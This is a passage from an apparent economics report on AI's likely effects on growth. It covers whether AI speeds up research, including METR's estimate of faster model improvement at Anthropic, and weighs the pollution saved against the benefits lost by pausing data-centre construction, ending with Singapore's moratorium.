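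Wachter and Wachter's long-run growth figure of about 7% a year comes from share prices. Large American companies pay annual dividends worth about 1% of their share price, and the paper assumes that investors want a return of 8% a year. Investors must therefore expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter attribute that growth to further jumps in AI, so the whole economy grows at 7% only once AI makes up nearly all of it. But American companies now return more cash by buying back their own shares than through dividends, and counting the buybacks would cut the implied growth by at least a percentage point.

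This method measures what managers and investors believe. Applied to the fibre carriers of 2000, it would have implied a huge rise in demand, which took years to arrive. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble. Over 40% of the $2,452 billion is their own estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance. They also hold the rest of the economy's productivity fixed, so their growth estimate excludes the spillovers to other industries that make a general-purpose technology valuable.

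Only some forecasts use past technologies as evidence. Acemoglu builds his estimate from task studies, and Wachter and Wachter compare their results with railways and the IT boom only after calculating them. Their comparison also overstates the IT boom, putting growth in GDP per person between 1995 and 2005 at 50%, about twice the actual increase after inflation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares its modest scenario to the internet and says its substantial one would exceed the internet or the railway, but only to help readers picture the results.

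Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate directly on history. They assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in the 1920s or computers did after 1995, which adds 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade. That is a reasonable guess at the size of a boom, but the 1920s came four decades after Edison's power station, and 1995 came more than three decades after the first chips. Expecting the same boom to start now means assuming that AI's users have already done most of their reorganising, and according to surveys of firms they have barely begun.

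## Whether AI makes further research cheaper

The formula behind most of those forecasts adds up savings on existing work and leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up invention. Scientists already use AI to write code, read papers and prove theorems, whereas electric motors did little to help anyone invent a better motor. If AI made research in general much cheaper, its spillovers could exceed those of the earlier programmes, and they would reach industries that never buy an AI product.

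### How new ideas depend on old ones

Economists usually describe invention with an equation that Paul Romer introduced in 1990 and Charles Jones revised in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant that sets the scale. λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. φ is positive if old ideas mostly help people find new ones, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries. Romer set φ at 1, so a fixed number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant rate for ever. Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen several-fold since the 1950s but growth had not risen, so φ must be well below 1.

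Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole American economy, they estimated that each 1% rise in total factor productivity makes the next 1% rise about 3% harder to get.

Suppose that new ideas get harder to find, so research effort must grow by 3% a year to keep productivity growing by 1%. AI then doubles research effort overnight, and effort continues to grow by 3% a year from that higher level. Productivity growth jumps to 2%, then slides back towards 1% as the easier ideas run out. Productivity is about 8% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, and eventually 26% higher. That is a large gain, but productivity growth stays above 1% only if AI keeps research effort growing faster than 3% a year.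 This could happen if each generation of AI does a lot to build the next.

Doubling research effort is also much harder than doubling the speed of some research steps. The table shows how many times faster a whole project goes when AI speeds up some steps and the others take as long as before.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Those steps go twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Those steps take no time |
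|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

If AI handles 60% of the work, making that part instantaneous rather than ten times as fast saves very little extra time, because the remaining 40% already takes up nearly all of it. Researchers can partly avoid this limit by changing how they work, for example by running more simulations and fewer experiments, so the table somewhat understates the possible speed-up.

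### What cheap computing did for science

Cheap chips also gave scientists a new research tool. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, which nobody had managed by hand. Useful weather forecasts came to reach about one day further ahead each decade, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015), though better satellites and methods contributed too.

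Chip design is the closest precedent for AI that improves AI, because engineers used computers built with one generation of chips to design the next. Chips kept improving rapidly, but only because companies employed 18 times as many researchers. Progress would surely have been slower without the computers, but they didn't make ideas easier to find overall, either in chips or in the economy as a whole.

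### Results that anyone may use

In 2026 AI companies published several important results that anyone can use for free. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Rubinstein confirmed by computer that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming that these hypotheses were true, and they no longer need that assumption. One of those theorems gives a quick and certain test of whether a number is prime. But encryption software already finds primes with a random test that almost never fails, so there is no foreseeable economic use.

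OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication could be more useful, since multiplying large tables of numbers is most of the work in running AI models. For two n-by-n tables, the best known method took about n^2.37 steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a method that takes about n^2.25 and a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, which spares others the search. Going by the exponents alone, the new method would take about a third as many steps when n is 10,000. But exponents ignore a constant multiplier, which was so large in earlier record-breaking methods that nobody used them. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's faster Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. By its formula, it would take about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million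 for a million data points, but it has yet to be shown to save time on a real machine.

Other results matter only to theorists. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions about how hard certain problems are, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model found. One running time falls from n² to n^1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps when n is a million. Computer scientists had used both assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and now have to recheck those arguments.

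The cryptography findings have a clearer economic use. In July, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Since nobody had deployed it, the discovery spared governments and companies the expense of replacing a flawed standard.

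Anthropic's later work on lattices, the mathematics behind most such systems, included a new quantum attack. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack doesn't break the main American standards, but expected it to improve. Engineers can now avoid the weaker designs, but attackers can read the papers too, so the public gains only if defenders act first.

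Better hurricane forecasts from AI are already in use. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. Conventional weather forecasting took a decade to gain about as much. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, but was only about as good at predicting their strength. Coastal towns get more time to evacuate and pay Google nothing for it. DeepMind also depended on a spillover, because it trained the model on decades of weather records that public agencies had collected.

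Outsiders can use these results, but they can't use the unreleased models that found several of them. Mathematics may also lose researchers. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. If many leave, some of the research effort that AI adds will only replace theirs.

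### Scientists save time, then wait for the laboratory

The best evidence on ordinary science is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech research group. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half used it every day, and most of the saved time went into more research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours is enough to do about 18% more work, if every other part of the research can keep up.

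Testing often can't keep up with the ideas AI helps produce. Nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI helped less in the laboratory, and Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds that scientists spend some of the saved time checking AI's work. The seven hours scientists reported saving may be too high, because Google sells AI and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The backlog is more believable because Google has no reason to exaggerate it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise identifies how to test the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

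Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of requests, the academics followed up, for example to ask for corrections or checks. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for an OpenAI research plan. In a 2025 survey cited in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, only 22% of American researchers thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Both groups could be right, since AI could speed up research without improving its quality.

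AI may also do more for a scientist's career than for science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* that scientists who use AI tools have more individual influence, while science covers a narrower range of topics. Part of each user's gain may therefore come from choosing topics where data are plentiful and many others already work. The study is too old to cover today's models, which need less specialised data.

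### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies have the most to gain from automating research and employ people who can do it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of one of them. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

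Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

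Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Part of the rise may also have come from the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improve two to three times as fast as others. Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, a little over halfway through METR's comparison period. If Anthropic's models followed Epoch AI's pattern, the switch alone would make the later period look roughly 1.5 times as fast.

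If METR is right, the effect on Anthropic's researchers must be much larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half the progress. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, so methods must have improved three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally,

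rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

and tripling the rate with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten now that researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. People often include extra tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, so that figure is probably too high.

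Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that computing for experiments stayed the same. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, in which tripling the pace of research takes 7.4 times the labour if computing is fixed, but only three times as much of each if both grow together. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. A company that triples its experiments to go three times as fast hasn't made each discovery much cheaper.

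Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The company may have changed quickly, or the two statements may be based on different measures. For the industry as a whole, a speed-up of 1.4 times seems a better guess than 2 times.

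Most of this gain stays inside the companies at first. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers, so it was deliberately holding back a knowledge spillover. Customers benefit once it releases a better model, and rivals still learn a good deal by imitation. But faster research at Anthropic doesn't by itself speed up a hospital laboratory, which has to wait for a model that is good at the laboratory's own work and then faces the bottlenecks that Codreanu and colleagues describe.

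### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organisations, more than the models, will limit how fast AI changes society. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their early tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers firmly rejected.

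That gap helps explain why mathematics has moved so fast. A computer can check every line of a proof, so an AI can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a new drug that way, so although the proofs are strong evidence of what AI can do, they are only weak evidence of how soon it will help biology.

People who expect faster change reply that AI research has few of these obstacles. It needs no patients or regulatory approval, and most of it happens on one company's computers. Cotra warns that the gains could compound, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottlenecks in METR's findings, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, similarly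 reports that METR found nothing obvious to stop further acceleration over the next year.

The reply is fairly convincing about progress inside AI companies, but less so about spillovers to everybody else, which need the results to pass through laboratories, regulators and factories. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5. AI could do more by picking better candidates, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Regulators might also accept simulations in place of some trials if AI became much more capable. Kapoor and colleagues want people to start identifying the obstacles to testing drugs on computers now.

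## Delaying data centres for climate reasons: what is saved and what is lost

Trials and laboratories already slow the arrival of AI's benefits. Some climate groups want governments to slow the building of data centres too, because much of the centres' electricity comes from coal and gas. Greenpeace's petition *World leaders* calls for a freeze on very large data centres until governments enforce strict climate, water and community standards. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) announced that communities across Europe would protest in early November for an immediate moratorium. Such a delay would cut some pollution but also hold back whatever good the data centres would have done, so judging it means valuing both.

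### What goes into the calculation

The value of a delay is

pollution damage avoided − damage that only moves or comes later − benefits postponed or lost

Delaying data centres helps the climate only if it lowers total emissions, either because they run for fewer years altogether or because they run on cleaner power. A local ban that sends a data centre elsewhere only moves the damage, which is called displacement. If a data centre opens a year late and also closes a year late, the same damage happens later. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne emitted in 2028 does about as much harm as one emitted in 2027. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from one more tonne, rise from $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 to $230 for one emitted in 2030. That is about 2% a year, and the agency also discounts future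 damage at about 2% a year, so postponing a tonne gains almost nothing.

Society loses far less when a benefit arrives late than when it never arrives. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million a year forever, starting now. At a discount rate of 7%, that is worth about $1,530 million today. If the discovery comes a year late, society loses the first $100 million, or 6.5% of the total. If it comes five years late, society loses 29%. Counting the whole value of AI as the loss from a one-year pause therefore treats delayed benefits as if they would never arrive.

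A pause also leaves existing data centres running, so the only benefits lost are those the delayed ones would have added. Suppose a hospital group, a bank and an advertiser each want the same amount of computing, and would gain $50 million, $20 million and $5 million from it. If there is only enough for two of them, the price rises until the advertiser drops out, and the shortage costs $5 million, well below the average gain of $25 million. However, scarce computing goes to whoever pays most, so a university laboratory with a useful project and no money could lose out to the advertiser.

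Wind, solar and nuclear plants mostly produce as much as they can regardless of demand, so extra electricity, and the pollution from making it, tends to come from gas or coal plants with spare capacity.

### What American data centres cost in pollution

An economist at Carnegie Mellon University, Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, put the damage at about $25 billion a year. The calculation starts with commercial data on about 2,800 data centres that were operating in 2025. For each one,

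electricity per year = power of the computers × overhead × 8,760 hours × 55%

The overhead is the building's total power divided by the power its computers use, and 55% is the assumed share of capacity in use. The total came to 251 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), 5–6% of American electricity generation.

Muller then multiplied each data centre's electricity use by the average emissions rate of its regional grid. Muller used an air pollution model to estimate how fine particles from power plants spread between counties and how many early deaths they caused, with each death valued at about $10 million. The local damage came to $4.6 billion, and carbon, at about $190 a tonne, added $20.0 billion.

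The total depends most on the carbon price. At about $50 a tonne, an earlier official figure, it falls to $9.9 billion. Economists estimate such prices by running a model of the climate and the economy with and without an extra tonne, then adding up the difference in deaths, harvests and flooding over the following centuries. Much of the harm comes late, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $5 today, and at 2% it counts as $14. Newer research on climate damage also explains some of the gap between the two carbon prices.

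Muller also found that the national damage is about 5% of what the data-processing industry adds to GDP. In North Dakota it is more than five times the industry's output. California has 37% of the output and 2% of the damage, presumably because many companies keep their staff and servers in different states. Data centres already planned in 2025 would use another 210 TWh and do $20.8 billion of damage a year, an increase of 85%. Cryptocurrency mines cause about a quarter of today's damage, so a delay aimed at them would give up very little of AI's benefit.

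AI's share of the damage is $3.7 billion, assuming that AI uses 15% of data-centre electricity. That figure of 15% is probably out of date, and AI must account for a much larger share of the planned sites. Muller calculates that the damage is 2.4% of the gain if AI raises GDP by 0.5%, and 12% if it raises GDP by only 0.1%. Because this compares all of AI's damage with all of its benefit, it is good evidence that AI as a whole is worth its pollution if the gains are that large, but it doesn't show whether a government should delay the next data centre.

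Average emissions also don't show what a new data centre changes, as *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) says of its own figures. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated that change directly in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They removed the data centres' demand from every hour between 2021 and 2025 and let the cheapest available plants meet the rest. They estimated that by 2025 data centres were adding between 5 and 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a month, depending on how heavily companies used them. Muller's figures imply about 9 million tonnes a month, so using averages doesn't seem to have distorted the national total much.

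The emissions saved by delaying a data centre depend on where it would be built. In New England and California, gas plants meet nearly all the extra demand, while coal plants meet a good part of it in the upper Midwest. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives emissions that work out at about 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour for gas and 0.95 for coal. At $190 a tonne, the climate damage per megawatt-hour is $76 for gas and $180 for coal. The coal figure is more than the roughly $130 that American businesses typically pay for a megawatt-hour.

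### Electricity and emissions worldwide

Data centres used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (International Energy Agency, April 2026). That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of global electricity demand given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Their consumption grew by 17% over the year, and consumption by data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity.

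The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that data centres cause about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. In 2026, the agency projected about 350 million tonnes in 2035. At $190 of damage a tonne, that would be $67 billion a year.

The growth will affect the United States most. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, models the American grid with and without growth in data centres. Under current policy, the growth adds 229–342 million tonnes of emissions a year by 2035, nearly as much as the IEA expects from all the world's data centres.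 The mismatch probably arises because the IEA assigns data centres their share of the emissions from the electricity mix, while Clemmer and colleagues count all the emissions that would not have happened without the growth. The American figure is more useful for judging a delay, but it depends on policy staying as unfavourable to clean power as it was when they ran the model.

### A one-year delay, worked through

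An AI data centre that draws a gigawatt at full load might use 7 TWh a year and cost $50 billion to build and equip, in line with common industry estimates. If $30 billion of that pays for chips that last five years and the rest pays for assets that last twenty, the centre costs about $10 billion a year to own and run, including electricity and a 7% return to investors.

Now suppose the data centre opens a year late and society loses that year for good. Scaling Muller's totals to 7 TWh gives avoided damage of $0.28 billion with carbon at $50 a tonne and $0.69 billion at $190. The lost benefit is what society as a whole would have gained that year minus the $10 billion cost, because the company can use its money elsewhere while it waits. The low value in the table is $0.1 billion, for a data centre that barely covers its costs. The high value is $2 billion, or 20 cents per dollar of cost,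 which is less than the roughly 30 cents a year that other people typically gain from a dollar of private research.

If a company builds elsewhere instead, the pollution and the benefits both move, so displacement shrinks the two sides equally. With a grid of the same kind at the new site,

value of delay = (1 − share displaced) × (damage avoided − benefit lost)

| Carbon price | Benefit lost | Value of delay, 20% displaced | Value of delay, 80% displaced |
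|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.1 billion | +$0.14 billion | +$0.04 billion |
| $190 | $0.1 billion | +$0.47 billion | +$0.12 billion |
| $50 | $2 billion | −$1.38 billion | −$0.34 billion |
| $190 | $2 billion | −$1.05 billion | −$0.26 billion |

Delaying a data centre is worthwhile if its net benefit is below about 3 cents per dollar of cost at the low carbon price, or 7 cents at the high one, which is nearly four times as much. Displacement makes the gain or loss from a delay smaller but doesn't reverse it. Nobody has measured the net benefit of one additional data centre. It could easily be negative if companies are overbuilding or mostly taking customers from one another, and a delay would then save money as well as carbon. It could also be far above 7 cents, because computing is scarce at the moment.

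Displacement can reverse the result when the new site has a dirtier grid. A data centre that moves from gas power to coal power emits 0.95 tonnes per megawatt-hour instead of 0.40. If more than 42% of the blocked construction (0.40 ÷ 0.95) moved from gas to coal, a ban would raise emissions. Displacement is likely to be high for now, because the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and while chips are the bottleneck, blocking one site mostly frees its chips for another.

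Delaying a data centre's connection to the grid costs much more than delaying the start of construction. Once the building is full of chips, the company has spent most of the money and the chips lose value while they sit idle, so a year's wait wastes billions of dollars.

A national pause that kept all the planned American data centres from running for a year would avoid at most Muller's $20.8 billion in damage, or about 0.06% of GDP. If AI eventually raises GDP by 1%, which is near the low end of the forecasts, each month's delay to that gain costs about $28 billion, so the pause would break even if it delayed AI's gains by about three weeks. If AI raises GDP by 8%, as in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the pause would break even at a delay of about three days. These break-even times are somewhat too short, because part of any rise in GDP pays for the extra equipment.

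How much a delay would postpone AI's benefits depends largely on whether computing is what limits them. Most firms have hardly begun to reorganise their work around AI, and as long as that is the obstacle, a year without new data centres might postpone very little. But companies also use computing to develop better models, and a year-long national pause would probably slow that by more than three weeks. Greenpeace objects to "risky, unregulated AI products" as well as to emissions, and people who think slower AI is safer would count the lost time as a gain, though that argument is separate from the climate one.

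### Five years without NSFNET or the early chip orders

Neither the government's chip purchases nor NSFNET used enough electricity to justify delaying them on climate grounds, but the benefits lost to a delay can be estimated in the same way. Information technology had raised American output by about 14% by the time its productivity boom ended around 2004. If delaying the chip orders of 1962–68 by five years had set that boom back by only one month, the loss would have been a twelfth of 14% of a year's GDP, or about $120 billion in 2000 dollars. Discounted at 7% to the mid-1960s, that is $11 billion. The government spent about $400 million on the orders, or $2.2 billion in 2000 dollars. So the orders were worth making on time even if a five-year delay would have held computing back by only a few weeks.

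NSFNET is harder to judge, because commercial carriers were selling internet service by 1989 and large companies had networks of their own. Delaying the $200 million programme by five years would have saved about $60 million in interest. Americans spent $39 billion on internet access in 2006, so if the delay had put the whole market a year behind, they would have bought about $39 billion less access by then. Providing the access also cost money, but even if only a third of that spending was a net gain, the loss would have been hundreds of times the saving. If other networks had filled the gap within a few months, most of that loss would not have happened.

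Nobody could have made these calculations at the time. In 1962 chips were far too expensive for most buyers, and the microprocessor was nine years away. The National Science Foundation built its network to give researchers access to supercomputers, so an analyst in 1986 would have counted only the researchers' time and concluded that waiting until 1991 would do very little harm.

The same analyst's method would have made the opposite error with the Clinch River reactor. Forecasts of scarce uranium made delay look dangerous, but waiting five years would have shown that uranium was staying cheap and saved much of the $1 billion that Congress spent before it cancelled the project. In any of these cases, an honest forecaster could have said only that waiting carried some chance of a very large loss. The same is true of AI, but people now know much more about it than anyone knew about chips in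 1962, because more than a billion people already use it.

### What waiting gains

A data centre can open without delay and still get most of the benefit of a cleaner grid, which is the most common reason to wait. One that opens in 2027 will also run on the cleaner grid of 2028 and every later year. A year's delay avoids only the emissions of the first year, probably the dirtiest, and the calculation above already counts them.

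Delaying data centres cuts emissions more if it changes which power plants companies build. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* examines what happens if American data centres grow about 30% faster than expected. Until 2030 there is little time to add new plants, so existing gas and coal plants meet 55–85% of the extra demand. By 2035, most of the new supply is solar and wind if clean technology is cheap, but if gas is cheap, companies build gas plants that could run for decades. In both cases, emissions from power generation end up 6–13% higher than in the baseline. A delay of a few years therefore helps little unless solar, batteries and grid connections become cheaper and faster in the meantime.

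Progress in cutting emissions isn't guaranteed. US coal generation rose by 13% in 2025 and total emissions by 2.4%, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects emissions 26–29% below their 2005 level in 2030 and 27–41% below it in 2040, so the low end of the range barely changes in ten years. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) reports that the IEA expects renewables to provide only about 45% of the extra electricity for data centres worldwide up to 2035, with gas-fired generation rising by 220–285 TWh.

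A data centre built later will also have better chips. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but some of this comes from software, which improves efficiency on old chips too. A data centre with a one-gigawatt connection will use about as much power whichever chips it holds, because its owner will sell the extra computing. Better chips therefore mostly raise the benefits of the delayed data centre. They cut emissions only if demand for AI stops growing as fast as efficiency improves, and demand could keep up because video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text question.

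The last gain from waiting a year would be learning whether customers are filling existing data centres, which would be very useful if the defenders of AI spending turn out to be wrong about demand.

### Does AI cut more carbon than it adds?

Delaying AI for climate reasons would be counterproductive if AI cut emissions by more than it added. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit. These applications include better control of heating and cooling in buildings, more efficient driving, and a better fuel mix in cement production. *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI Hyperscalers* (Falk and Gaffney, 2026) cites a higher estimate by Stern and colleagues of 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly 6–9% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Falk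 and Gaffney work for the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, a climate organisation that discloses that some AI companies are members.

Both estimates assume that people adopt the technology widely, and the IEA says there is "no momentum" to ensure this. Self-driving cars could also cancel part of the saving by drawing passengers away from trains. The balance looks even closer in the agency's 2026 work. Known uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%.

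In *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of “Sustainable AI”*, a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, Jansen and Thorne think the promise that AI will solve the climate problem does harm, because governments that believe it put off measures that already work. They also point out that oil companies buy AI to find and extract more oil. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, whose research centre wants carbon targets for data centres, sees a real risk that emissions from the build-out will exceed any climate gains.

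The effect of a delay depends less on AI's total emissions savings than on how much of them the next data centres would bring about. Muller's planned American sites would emit about 90 million tonnes a year, so a one-year pause on them would raise emissions overall only if it also delayed more than about 6% of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of savings by a year. That seems unlikely, because programs that control boilers or plan delivery routes are small and run on ordinary servers. The better argument for AI is that large models might lead to a cheaper battery or solar cell, which the IEA's figure leaves out. Such a discovery could outweigh all the other effects on emissions, but nobody can say how much sooner another gigawatt of computing would bring it about.

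### A pause, a carbon price or a clean-power rule

Economists generally prefer a price on carbon, and more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement in favour of one in 2019. A price makes companies weigh each project's emissions against its benefits, using what they know about the project. If the one-gigawatt data centre ran on gas, carbon at $190 a tonne would add about $530 million, or 5%, to its annual costs of $10 billion. With coal it would add about 13%. Unlike a pause, which stops good and bad projects alike, a price would stop projects that are barely worthwhile and let most others go ahead, while giving them good reason to choose clean power and a cleaner region.

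The European Union already puts a price on carbon emissions, which weakens the climate case for a European moratorium on data centres. Power stations there need a permit for each tonne they emit, and the EU caps the number of permits. If fewer data centres need power, permits become cheaper and other companies can use the spare ones, so total emissions fall by much less than the data centres would have caused. The EU cancels some surplus permits, which preserves part of the saving.

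The United States has no national carbon price, and the main alternative there is to require clean power. Clemmer and colleagues want data centres to run on carbon-free electricity from new plants. They estimate that restoring federal tax credits for clean energy would cut power-plant emissions by 33% between 2026 and 2035, even if data centres' demand more than doubled. They also estimate that a policy that nearly eliminated those emissions by 2050 would raise wholesale electricity costs by 7%, with climate benefits worth several times the added cost.

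How well such a rule works depends on how it defines "new". If a data centre buys power from an existing wind farm, the farm's former customers may go back to gas. Falk and Gaffney therefore want companies to match their demand, ideally hour by hour, with additional clean power in the same region. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, found that letting data centres shift their work to other hours always lowered costs but could raise emissions in places with few renewables, because it let non-renewable plants there run more steadily.

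Supporters of a pause can reply that a town or county can't tax carbon or restore a federal tax credit, but it can often refuse planning permission. A freeze also gives it bargaining power. Greenpeace's proposed freeze is closer to a clean-power rule than it sounds, since it would end once governments enforced the standards the group wants, including 100% renewable power. But under a clean-power rule, a company that builds its own solar farm and batteries can start as soon as they are ready, while a freeze makes it wait for the government to act, however clean its project is.

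## What happened where data-centre building was paused

Amsterdam, Singapore and the Dublin area have all stopped or restricted new data centres, and in July 2026 New York became the first American state to do so. These pauses give some direct evidence of how much building a ban prevents and how much it only moves elsewhere. The evidence is thin because economists don't seem to have published a careful estimate of what would have happened in any of these places without the pause. This section therefore relies on construction counts and electricity statistics.

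### Singapore and its neighbour Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, although the government confirmed this publicly only at the end of 2020, according to DCD's *After the moratorium*. Data centres use a lot of land, water and energy, and the government wanted their growth to fit its climate commitments, according to *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022) from IMDA, the telecoms regulator. The government lifted the pause in January 2022, but companies now have to compete for small allocations. Four operators won about 80 megawatts (MW) between them in July 2023 (EDB, 2023). The second round, which opened in December 2025, offers 200 MW for low-carbon data centres, according to Mallesons' *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*.

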